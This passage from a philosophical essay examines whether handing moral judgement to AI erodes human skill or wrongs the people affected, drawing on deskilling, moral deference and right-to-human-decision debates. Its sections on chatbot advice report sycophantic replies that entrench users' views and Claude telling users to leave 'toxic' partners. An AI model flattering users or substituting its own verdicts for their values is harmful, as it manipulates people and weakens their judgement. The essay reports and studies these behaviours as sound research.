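Vallor thinks the loss of skill would matter even if machines made fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She also doubts that a human supervisor would solve the problem. To be fit to overrule a decision, a supervisor must have made many similar decisions and been corrected by people who were already good at them. An operator who oversees dozens of drones, with a fraction of a second to veto each shot, gets no such training. The lender would have the same difficulty if Joan used a legal right to have a person review its decision to refuse her. Ten years after the lender automated its decisions, the reviewer might never have decided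 an application.

Danaher (2019), in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, makes the broader prediction that automation will push moral agency into the background at work, in government and in private life, where people already let software match them with partners and manage their fitness. Human beings are both moral agents, who can take responsibility for their actions, and moral patients, who are owed good treatment but, in that role, do not set and pursue moral goals of their own. Danaher compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. An official who refuses someone benefits because an algorithm flags possible fraud, without understanding why it did so, is little more than a "rubber stamp". Danaher concedes that people who lose agency in one area may use it more in another, so his conclusion holds only if agency declines in all the main areas at once.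 Chan (2020), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher has not yet shown that most people will give in to the temptation to rely too much on AI.

Schwarz (2021) argues in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* that soldiers can lose moral skill even if they still approve every strike. Targeting software presents a situation as data to act on quickly, whereas ethical thinking is slow and often ends without a clear answer. Operators who work this way come to treat ethics as a matter of applying the right code. Schwarz borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" to describe how doing right becomes easier in situations one has already thought through, and argues that this ability atrophies when machines make the morally relevant choices. She cites research that lists loss of skill among the drawbacks of decision aids, but she herself extends the point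 to ethical skill. Güneysu (2026) similarly predicts in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* that soldiers will slacken and lose virtues they normally acquire by repetition on the job.

Vallor also describes how technology could build moral skill. Software could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their past decisions matched their own standards of honour and restraint. The lender's equivalent would be a system that flagged Joan's unexplained gap and prompted an underwriter to find out the reason. Vallor adds that an army can deskill its officers without computers, by giving them legalistic templates and decision trees to follow. She considers it an empirical question whether a particular technology deskills people.

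### What practice teaches

Practice does not always improve judgement. On Vallor's account, learners need to find out about their mistakes, and the lender's underwriters seldom could, because they never saw what became of the people they refused. An underwriter who had distrusted employment gaps for twenty years might have become quicker and more confident without becoming fairer. The moral side of the decision is even harder to learn from, since no later record shows whether a refusal was fair. The underwriters may therefore have been learning little from the practice that automation took away.

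Some practice may even do harm. *A Taste of Armageddon* examines whether autonomous weapons could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting damage that can follow from killing. The paper treats this injury as a deterioration of character. If that is right, handing some of the killing to machines might protect the virtues that Vallor wants to preserve.

Australian National University's research plan *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* considers whether people could learn to judge well purely by thinking. The researchers expect to answer that good judgement requires noticing what is morally relevant, which people are unlikely to do without experience. This seems right, but much of that experience comes from outside the delegated task. An underwriter who no longer reads files still has to be fair to colleagues and honest with friends. Knowing what a gap in a work history can mean is a more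 specific skill and is probably easier to lose.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

Researchers have tested the fourth step, from lack of practice to loss of skill, mainly on technical skills. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious tissue, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%.

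The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Critics noted that the number of colonoscopies rose by about three-quarters over the same period, so tiredness or haste might explain part of the fall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that such evidence cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

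| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their rate in the last phase was also higher than at the start, but this gain almost disappeared when the researchers took account of which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's rate. For all 13 doctors together, the trial cannot rule out a fall of up to about four percentage points.

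There is also slight evidence of upskilling. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained without it, and linked training with AI to better performance later. The study used existing records and included only six doctors.

These results are weak evidence about moral skill, whether or not they show a loss of medical skill. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, so doctors can learn from their mistakes and researchers can count them. No comparable test can show whether Joan's refusal was fair, so mistakes of that kind are harder to learn from or count.

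### How a chatbot's advice changes moral verdicts

Experiments on moral judgement have mostly measured immediate influence. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants first read an argument for or against the sacrifice. ChatGPT had written both, giving inconsistent answers to the same question. Participants' judgements tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without reading it.

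Changing one's mind after reading an argument may be a sign of moral skill, and is not a loss of it. Most participants did not notice the influence, which is more troubling because people can hardly correct for advice that they think had no effect on them.

Sycophantic advice, which tells people what they want to hear, may do more damage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025) with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. Arendt thought that judging requires looking at a matter from other people's standpoints, and a chatbot that agrees with the user gives them less reason to do so.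 But the experiments measured attitudes shortly after the advice, so they cannot show whether years of such advice make people worse at judging without it.

### How often people hand over value judgements

A study by Sharma and colleagues, which Anthropic published, examined how people use the company's chatbot, Claude. Language models rated 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort what users believe, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

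The ratings for value judgements had three levels above "none". In a mild case, a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values. In a moderate case, Claude regularly acts as the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by telling users whether they are good people. In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". In its summary, Anthropic reports rates of about 1 in 70 conversations for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for severe. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 48,000 severe cases daily.

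The moderate and severe cases were most often about people in the user's life. Claude called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave them. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment.

To find out how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. This does not prove that people prefer to hand over their judgement, because nobody rated an alternative reply that left the judgement to them. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have adopted a value judgement that was not their own or acted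 against their values. But the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up.

The rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale many mild cases could still have been counted as moderate. A user who asks "am I wrong?" may also be starting to reflect on their conduct rather than avoiding reflection. In the main sample, the researchers found no user who had demonstrably adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation.

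Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, and explicitly not by a loss of capacity. Their study is therefore evidence about Vallor's third step, because some people in it asked a machine for moral verdicts that they could have tried to reach themselves. It cannot test the fourth step, because the researchers examined single conversations and did not measure how well the same people judged later. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether people had changed how they used Claude or different people had started rating it.

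### A study that could follow moral skill over years

None of these studies followed anyone's moral skill through years of delegation. The researchers at the Australian National University wrote that they could not wait for such a study, and proposed laboratory experiments instead. Participants would do a task in which they, a machine, or both made the moral decisions, and would then get a chance to cheat. This could detect a short-term change in honesty, but it would not measure moral skill, because a person's honesty doesn't show how well they weigh a hard case.

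Lenders could run a better test over five years. Suppose 105 offices are about to adopt the same model and are randomly divided into three equal groups. In the first group, the software decides every application. In the second, the comparison group, underwriters keep deciding every application without a score. In the third, the software decides 90% of applications, and underwriters decide a random 10% without seeing the score. The Australian researchers suggest this kind of random sampling to keep people in practice.

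Every six months, all the underwriters would work through a set of invented files without software. Some files would contain a fact that ought to matter, such as a year spent caring for a parent or a hint that a relative had pressed the applicant to borrow. Others would contain a detail that ought not to matter, such as a foreign-sounding name. Assessors who did not know which group an underwriter belonged to would record whether the underwriter noticed the important fact, asked about anything missing and ignored the irrelevant detail. The assessors would need to agree on which facts matter, though not on who should get a loan. Deciding which facts matter is itself a moral judgement, so the assessors should include borrowers. A separate test of how well underwriters predict defaults would help distinguish moral skill from technical skill.

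If practised underwriters notice the important fact 70% of the time, the study would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Colleagues in the same office tend to think alike, and even a correlation of 0.05 between their answers would raise the number to about 700, or 35 offices of twenty people, in each group. The researchers should analyse new recruits separately, because Vallor's argument implies that they will never acquire the skill. Every office could go back to deciding by hand for a final six months, to show whether a lost skill returns.

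### Whether the loss would be new or serious

People have relied on priests, lawyers and rule books for far longer than they have relied on software. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not harmful in itself, since children rightly rely on their parents. Machines are therefore not a unique threat, but moral skill may not survive every kind of reliance. Vallor's templates and decision trees suggest that rule books can erode it too. The effect depends largely on whether an adviser gives reasons. The Australian researchers imagine an AI that replaces a high court and issues rulings without explaining them. Lawyers would then learn to predict its rulings instead of thinking about what could justify them. A chatbot that explains its advice avoids this problem, but its explanations may still flatter the user.

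Delegating routine cases might also free people to think about hard ones. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. An institution can use the time saved to let people think longer, but it can just as easily use it to employ fewer of them. Easy cases also train people for hard ones. The Australian plan cites a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation". One of these is that a system that handles the simple cases leaves people with the difficult ones and without the practice they need. An underwriter who saw only disputed refusals would have to interpret Joan's gap without having read many ordinary files.

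The most serious reply is that unaided human judgement may have been poor to begin with. Virginia's judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same risk score, and most of the bail judges in one study did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. If a skill was never good, the people it affected lose little when it disappears. Vallor partly accepts this, suggesting that automated warfare be limited to situations where human judgement consistently leads to intolerable errors. The sentencing disparities are better evidence of bad moral judgement than the bail study, which mostly shows judges predicting badly. A judge who predicts badly may still know how much weight a defendant's liberty deserves.

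An institution needs some people with moral skill even if its staff judged individual cases badly, because somebody has to choose its labels and thresholds and revise them as moral standards change. A model trained on old decisions tends to reproduce the values behind them. The managers who chose the 0.80 threshold could consult underwriters who had spent years reading applications. In twenty years, their successors may have to decide whether ninety days late should still count as bad, with no colleagues who have ever decided whether to lend to someone.

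## Whether handing over judgement is wrong even when the machine is right

Suppose the lender kept its underwriters in practice, and its model still made fewer mistakes than any of them. The worries about lost skill and undiscovered errors would then largely disappear. Some philosophers think it would still be wrong to leave Joan's application to the model, while others think the lender should do so.

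### The case for the more accurate decision-maker

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that identified defective water pipes. According to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the tool was highly effective, but the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people make the choices, and they found defective pipes far less often. As a result, some families presumably drank from bad pipes for longer.

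The same reasoning applies to decisions about people. Patients need the right diagnosis, and claimants need the benefit the law gives them, more than they need a particular kind of decision-maker. An institution that refuses a more accurate and consistent system therefore leaves some people worse off, though it can't identify them. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that those people have a right to demand that the machine decide their cases.

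Medicine provides some of the best current evidence. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same kind of simulated cases step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the rates were 80% and 47%. If the rates for the hard cases held in a hospital, the system would correctly diagnose 470 more of every 1,000 such patients than the physicians would.

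The benchmark results may not hold. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays TechCrunch's objection that the study tested internists and general practitioners, while specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. Specialists would probably have narrowed the gap between the doctors and the system. Even so, a hospital would need a good reason to ignore a difference this large. Microsoft has begun working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

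The study shows much less about moral choices. Doctors had already established the diagnosis in each case, so the researchers could mark the answers. There is no such answer to whether a frail woman of ninety should have a risky operation, which depends on how she weighs a few more months of life against weeks in hospital. Researchers could compare a machine's moral verdicts with those of experts, but agreement wouldn't show that the verdicts were right, because the experts could be mistaken.

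Accuracy still matters to moral decisions, because many unfair decisions rest on factual mistakes. The lender refuses carers partly because its formula rates them as worse borrowers than they are. Correcting that mistake would help Joan more than a long discussion of fairness among people who made the same mistake.

The accuracy argument also depends on what people measure accuracy against. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm produced it, if sound methods, competent experts and scientific scrutiny support it. He holds that high accuracy alone is not enough, and his example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect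 separation. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than guessing, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that a person's face could justify anyone in believing that the person is a criminal.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the related objection that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what institutions can count and leave out qualitative facts, which changes the nature of the decision. A lender that stops asking whether a borrower could carry the debt, and instead asks whether she will fall ninety days behind, may answer the new question better than its underwriters ever answered the old one. This is a strong objection to careless comparisons of accuracy, but it doesn't apply when people and machines are used to answer the same question, as they were with Flint's pipes.

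### Taking moral verdicts on trust

The philosopher Robert Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions. A person who wonders whether to eat a steak, or to sacrifice one stranger to save five, types in the question and gets a reliable answer. Someone who follows the app practises moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because another source gives it, without grasping the reasons for it.

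Many people feel uneasy about relying on this app but not about relying on an accurate map. Sarah McGrath (2009), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*, asks why. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and it should make sense to consult those people as one consults an accountant. McGrath thinks philosophers who believe in moral facts have to explain why doing so seems odd.

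Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, explains it by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow and give an explanation of it, and can reach the right conclusion about a similar case. Suppose the app tells a loan officer to disregard Joan's year away from work. An officer who understands why would also know what to do about a man who left his job to nurse a friend, but one who merely trusts the app would have to ask again. Hills also holds that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, which requires knowing those reasons.

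Howell is more concerned with character. A moral belief that comes from an app may remain isolated from a person's feelings, habits and other beliefs. The officer may approve Joan's loan as instructed and still regard her as a shirker. Howell argues that deference can reveal a lack of virtue or make virtue harder to acquire, though he does not conclude that it is always wrong.

Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies that people ask one another for moral advice all the time and are often right to. Someone who suspects that self-interest is clouding their view of a quarrel does well to ask a fair-minded friend and accept the answer. Sliwa attributes much of the unease about relying on such advice to the examples philosophers choose. If a man needs to be told that cruelty is wrong, the fault is his ignorance, not his decision to ask.

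David Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, defends deference by appealing to the risk to other people. Suppose that in 100 hard cases a loan officer would treat 20 people unfairly and the app would treat 5 unfairly. An officer who decides alone, in order to act from moral understanding, treats 15 more people unfairly than one who defers to the app. Enoch thinks this gives the officer's own moral achievement too much importance. He accepts that understanding is valuable and that the deferring officer lacks it, but denies that this justifies wronging somebody.

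Enoch's argument is very persuasive about officials, since Joan is entitled to a fair decision but not to an underwriter of good character. It is less persuasive about acts whose value depends mostly on the motive. An apology, for example, is worth little if the person apologising is following an app and has no idea what they did wrong.

Howell stipulates that the app is reliable, however. Before relying on a real one, somebody would have to check its verdicts on cases where the answer is already clear, and would need moral judgement to know which cases those are. They would also need some grasp of the reasons to tell whether success on easy cases was likely to carry over to hard ones. A society therefore could not defer to the app about everything at once and still know that it was reliable, though not every officer would need to understand every verdict.

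### When to follow the machine

A doctor who disagrees with a reliable diagnostic system faces a similar question about facts. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) compares two answers. What he calls *AI preemptionism* holds that the system's output should replace the doctor's own reasons. He defends the *total evidence* view, on which the doctor should treat the output as one weighty reason and combine it with the others.

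There is a simple argument for preemptionism. Suppose a disease is either present or absent, the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, the doctor is right in 70, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of those and the doctor in 7. A doctor who always follows the system gets 90 cases right. One who follows their own view in a random half of the disagreements gets only 80 right. But a doctor who overrules the system in just five cases, and is right in four of them, gets 93. Whether the doctor should be able to overrule the system therefore depends on whether they can pick out such cases.

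Lange offers guidance on picking them. The doctor should withhold or revisit deference in any of these circumstances:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The doctor has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Joan's letter about her father would meet the last condition, because the formula has no input for it. If none of the conditions applies, the doctor should defer. In ordinary cases this comes close to the preemptionism that Lange rejects. But he expects a user who keeps checking the conditions to stay mentally engaged and keep more of their expertise.

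The user has to be able to tell whether one of Lange's conditions applies. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, describes somebody who will adopt an animal if it is a dog and must decide without seeing it. A classifier with an excellent record reports how likely the animal is to be a dog. Unknown to the user, every wolf in the classifier's training pictures stood in snow, so it recognises wolves by the snow. Babushkina concludes that a responsible decision-maker has to evaluate the reasons for believing an output rather than simply accept it. A user who knew how the classifier worked would ask where the photograph was taken. A user relying on Lange's conditions would have no reason to ask, because nothing would seem wrong.

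Understanding matters in this example because it prevents mistakes. Someone who cared only about outcomes could agree, but would stop asking for understanding once testers had ruled out faults like the snow. Hills would still want the person to understand, at least for moral decisions.

### Advisers that inspire instead of commanding

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, ask whether machines could give moral advice in a way that increases understanding. They distinguish two ways of learning from somebody. They call it deference when Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she relies on his word, and inspiration when he points to the window and she sees the rain for herself.

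A belief that rests on deference is only as secure as the authority behind it. If Sonja discovers that an adviser was a fraud, she has reason to doubt everything she learned from him. Inspiration doesn't depend on the source in this way. In another of their examples, Sonja is a biologist, and Rahij, who hasn't read her new paper, makes his usual joke that she has botched the statistics. The joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A language model could likewise help someone notice a moral consideration even if the model has no beliefs.

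Landes and colleagues want artificial moral advisers to improve people's motives, so that people do the right thing for its own sake. An adviser that issues verdicts without reasons might improve a person's conduct, but the person would go back to acting as before if they lost access to it. Landes and colleagues therefore favour Socratic advisers, which question users instead of instructing them. Such an adviser might ask the loan officer what the employment field is meant to detect, and whether Joan's year away is evidence of it.

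This design is attractive for teaching, but its results depend on the officer. A tired or prejudiced officer could hear the question about Joan's year away and refuse her anyway. Enoch's objection also applies here, since Joan is harmed if the officer learns slowly. The lender could reduce that harm by using the Socratic adviser in training, with old files, and a more directive system for live applications.

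Questions also influence the conclusions people reach. An adviser draws the officer towards approval by asking about Joan's father, and towards refusal by asking about her savings. In the ChatGPT experiment on sacrificing one person to save five, most participants did not notice that an argument had influenced them. The influence of a well-chosen question may be even harder to notice.

### Susienka's argument from moral weight

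Most of these writers are concerned with the person who decides. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that delegation can also wrong the person whom the decision is about, even if the machine always reaches the same verdict as human experts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions cut to the core of a person's life, and the people who normally make them have duties to that particular person. Doctors have such duties to their patients, and judges to defendants.
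2. Everyone has a claim to *recognition respect*, the respect that people deserve simply for being human moral agents. Susienka takes this idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall.
3. In these decisions, recognition respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight. That person must endorse the judgement as their own and understand what it will mean for this individual's life.
4. A machine cannot bear the weight, because it has no self-consciousness, does not share human vulnerability and cannot take responsibility.
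5. A person who merely reports the machine's conclusion does not bear the weight either.
6. When a machine decides, therefore, the individual does not receive the recognition respect they deserve, even if the verdict is correct.

The argument applies even when there is no harm and no mistake, so it doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. If a machine gives a prisoner exactly the sentence a wise judge would have given him, he still hasn't had a judge look at him and decide.

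Susienka also argues that delegating judgement affects the people who delegate. Following John Dewey, she holds that democracy depends on citizens having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence in person may begin to ask whether the law is too harsh, and automating sentences removes one of the occasions for asking that question. This second argument is a prediction about how people will behave, and Susienka offers no measurements to support it.

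Premise 4 is plausible for current systems, though people who think machines could become conscious would not accept that it will always hold. Susienka replies that even a machine that could bear the weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another.

Premise 3 is harder to defend. Many countries pay a state pension from a fixed age. No official considers what the money will mean to each pensioner, and the stakes can be very high, yet hardly anybody feels disrespected. Susienka could answer that applying the pension rule doesn't involve assessing the person, whereas deciding a prison sentence does. That seems right, but then high stakes alone do not create the duty. Somebody must also be assessing the individual or exercising discretion about them.

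Susienka also complains that a statistical judgement is about people who resemble the individual in a few respects, and says that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". This is too strong, because a doctor who tells a patient that nine in ten people with her results recover has told her something useful. An experienced underwriter relies on remembered cases too. Joan's better complaint is that the formula left out a fact about her that would have changed the forecast, but this concerns accuracy, so it would not apply to a machine that was right.

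In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) gives a better account of what attention to the individual might add. She draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, for whom seeing another person justly is a task that never ends. On this view, noticing what matters about a defendant is already part of judging, so a judge does not collect neutral facts first and evaluate them afterwards. Having a fixed picture of somebody already means misperceiving them. A non-autistic parent, for example, can gradually learn to read an autistic child's gestures. Van Grunsven thinks law at its best helps a whole society to see people better in this way.

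Van Grunsven acknowledges that people often fail at this, and that the law has also made some groups harder to see. Technology can help. Communication devices, for example, have changed how others perceive autistic people who do not speak. Her account therefore supports keeping occasions for people to learn to see one another, without assuming that any particular judge will see well.

### The official who barely reads the file

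A benefits official with four minutes to decide a claim might glance at a summary and sign the refusal, even when a family's home depends on the outcome. A human would have made that decision, but nobody would have borne its moral weight in Susienka's sense. Her argument therefore cannot support a right to a human decision regardless of how it is made.

Susienka accepts much of this. She doubts that people who can overrule a machine would often do so, given the pressure to conform, and worries that they will mainly take the blame. Green reached a similar conclusion, finding that rules requiring human oversight rarely lead to real checking. The right Susienka has in mind must be a right to a decision by someone with the time and authority to think about the case.

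In the hurried official's defence, a person can at least recognise the failure. If the family confronted the official, the official might feel ashamed and look again, whereas software cannot feel shame. But this difference is small if the office never lets claimants meet the official. The family could also confront the director who installed a machine, and the director can feel shame too.

Suppose, for illustration, that among 1,000 families, hurried officials would wrongly decide 150 claims, careful officials 100, and a machine 50. Replacing the hurried officials with the machine would spare 100 families a wrong decision, and the rest would lose very little recognition. Replacing the careful officials would spare only 50 families, and all 1,000 would lose an official who had thought about them. Susienka's argument gives a reason to hesitate in the second case. But because it doesn't establish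 how much recognition is worth, it can't settle whether preserving that recognition justifies 50 more wrong decisions.

Careful attention is also expensive. If an institution promises human decisions but does not pay for the extra hours they take, hurried officials will make most of them.

Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer it. She would let them choose an AI judge. This fits the idea that recognition respect belongs to the individual, who can waive it, but it fits less well with her claim that delegation degrades the decision-maker, since the defendant's consent would not undo that.

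### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that there is a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the details to public deliberation. She cites Huq as an advocate of such a right, but Huq argues against it.

Huq considers four grounds on which someone might defend a general right to a human decision:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
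- Individuals have an interest in taking part in the decision and in offering or receiving reasons.
- Machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned, or might not treat people as individuals.
- Machine decisions might have harmful effects on society at large.

Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He thinks the limits on machine decisions should come from what the technology can do. It suits decisions that institutions make in large numbers and have enough past data on, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail, but not many of the questions that courts settle at trial. Where machine decisions are suitable, Huq thinks that concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination call for an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether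 humans or machines make them.

Huq also argues that the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people choose a system's data, design and use. In his view, the dispute is mainly about when people take part in the decision. For Joan, a right to a human decision would require someone to take part after she applied, while looking at her file.

Some stories show the need for more accurate decisions, even though they seem to show the need for human ones. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the error. Taylor needed that person's help because the check was wrong. With an accurate check, she would have had her housing without anyone's intervention.

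Individual appeals to a human reviewer can make matters worse. In an essay for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that most of the parents who appeal against low grades are wealthy and that the grades are correct. Suppose a formula gives 50 of 1,000 pupils the wrong grade. On appeal, reviewers correct 8 of these but also raise 40 grades that were right. There are now 82 wrong grades, and the pupils whose parents did not appeal gain nothing. Huq therefore wants reviewers to examine not only individual cases but also how well the whole tool performs and whether it can be improved.

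This proposal would help Joan more than a second underwriter with four minutes would, provided that "well-calibrated" is defined strictly. A score can be statistically calibrated and still hide how often carers repay, or help cause the defaults it predicts. Huq's right would have to cover the choice of inputs and the effects of using the forecast, or the lender could satisfy it while continuing to refuse carers.

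The philosopher John Tasioulas gives the process of deciding more weight than Huq does. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023) starts from Socrates' question of how one should live, which requires asking what makes a human life worthwhile. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he criticises treating ethics as a matter of producing the best outcomes. People also care about the procedures that lead to those outcomes, though how much procedure matters varies. A patient may care almost entirely about whether a cancer diagnosis is right, but a convicted criminal has reason to want to be sentenced by a fellow human being, who can take responsibility for the sentence and is subject to the same law.

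Tasioulas's contrast explains why the Microsoft study and Susienka's argument conflict less than they seem to. The study is about diagnosis, while bearing moral weight matters more when somebody has to decide whether to withdraw treatment and then tell the family. A hospital could give the first task to a machine and keep the second for a doctor. Susienka groups doctors with judges, but doctors have duties of both kinds.

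Joan's loan falls in between. The lender owes her fair treatment, but it has no long-standing relationship with her, and a refusal does not condemn her as a prison sentence would. On Tasioulas's approach, the case for a human decision would be weaker for her than for a defendant. It would grow stronger if this were the only lender in town, or if losing the van meant losing her livelihood. Laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR apply a single test to all significant automated decisions and do not draw these distinctions.

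### An objection to one class of uses

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to *predictive optimization* rather than to machines as such. They use the term for cases where an institution uses machine learning to predict a future outcome in order to make a decision about an individual. The lender's model fits this definition. A system that diagnoses an existing tumour does not, because it does not predict the future. Nor does a rule that people write themselves, such as lending to anybody with a certain income.

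Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential uses to examine in depth. They then developed seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome that developers can measure often differs from the one that matters.
- The people in the training data often differ from those about whom the institution decides.
- Nobody can predict some social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning.
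- Technical adjustments cannot fully remove differences in how well a system works for different groups.
- The people affected have little chance to contest the decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

Wang and colleagues found that the objections applied to all eight uses and that redesigning the systems would not easily avoid them. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone deploys it.

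Most of these objections deny that the machine is right in the sense that matters. Developers justify predictive optimization by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues argue that it does not deliver them. Someone who cares only about outcomes could accept their whole argument without believing human judgement has any special value. The objection about contesting decisions is different, because a person might reasonably want to be able to dispute even a correct decision.

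Even a perfect forecast may not lead to a good decision. The lender could predict exactly which borrowers would default on its standard loan and still make a poor decision by refusing them, because some would not default if they could pay less in months when they earned less. A forecast of who will default under the present terms gives the lender no reason to consider changing those terms.

The main problem with Wang and colleagues' argument is that human underwriters predict too. Underwriters also rely on past borrowers who may differ from present ones, and applicants adjust their behaviour to please them. If repayment is hard to predict with or without machine learning, removing the model won't make it easier. The evidence on bail, where following an algorithm could have reduced both crime and jailing, suggests that a flawed model can still make better decisions than people, who are also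 flawed. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense if the existing arrangement is tolerable, but in Flint it left bad pipes in use.

An institution can also stop trying to predict individuals. It might lend small sums to everybody who meets published criteria, or allocate limited places by lottery. Joan would still have nobody who takes moral responsibility for her case. But the lender would not be claiming to know what she in particular will do, and she could easily check whether it had followed its own criteria.

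### What the disagreement turns on

Suppose the lender approves Joan's loan and sends her a warm letter explaining that the year she spent with her father should not count against her. The decision and the reasons are both correct. Joan later learns that a machine made the decision and wrote the letter, and that nobody at the lender had opened her file.

If judgement matters only for its outcomes, Joan has lost nothing. She has her van, and the lender should use the same system for the next applicant. People who hold this view would change their minds only if they learned that the system makes worse decisions elsewhere, or that relying on it will lead to worse ones later.

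If judgement matters because it involves understanding, then whether the lender was wrong to hand it over depends on whether anyone there understands why a year spent caring for someone should not count against a borrower. If someone does, and could explain the reason and apply it to a kind of case new to the machine, the lender has kept what matters. If no one does, the lender has acted rightly by luck or by trusting the machine, and it couldn't defend the decision to an investor who demanded that it stop lending to carers.

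If the value lies in a relationship between people, Joan has lost something no matter who understands the reasons. The letter led her to believe that a person had considered her situation, when no one had. How much this matters depends on her relationship with the lender. Many borrowers would not mind, but a woman who received such a letter about her husband's last days probably would.

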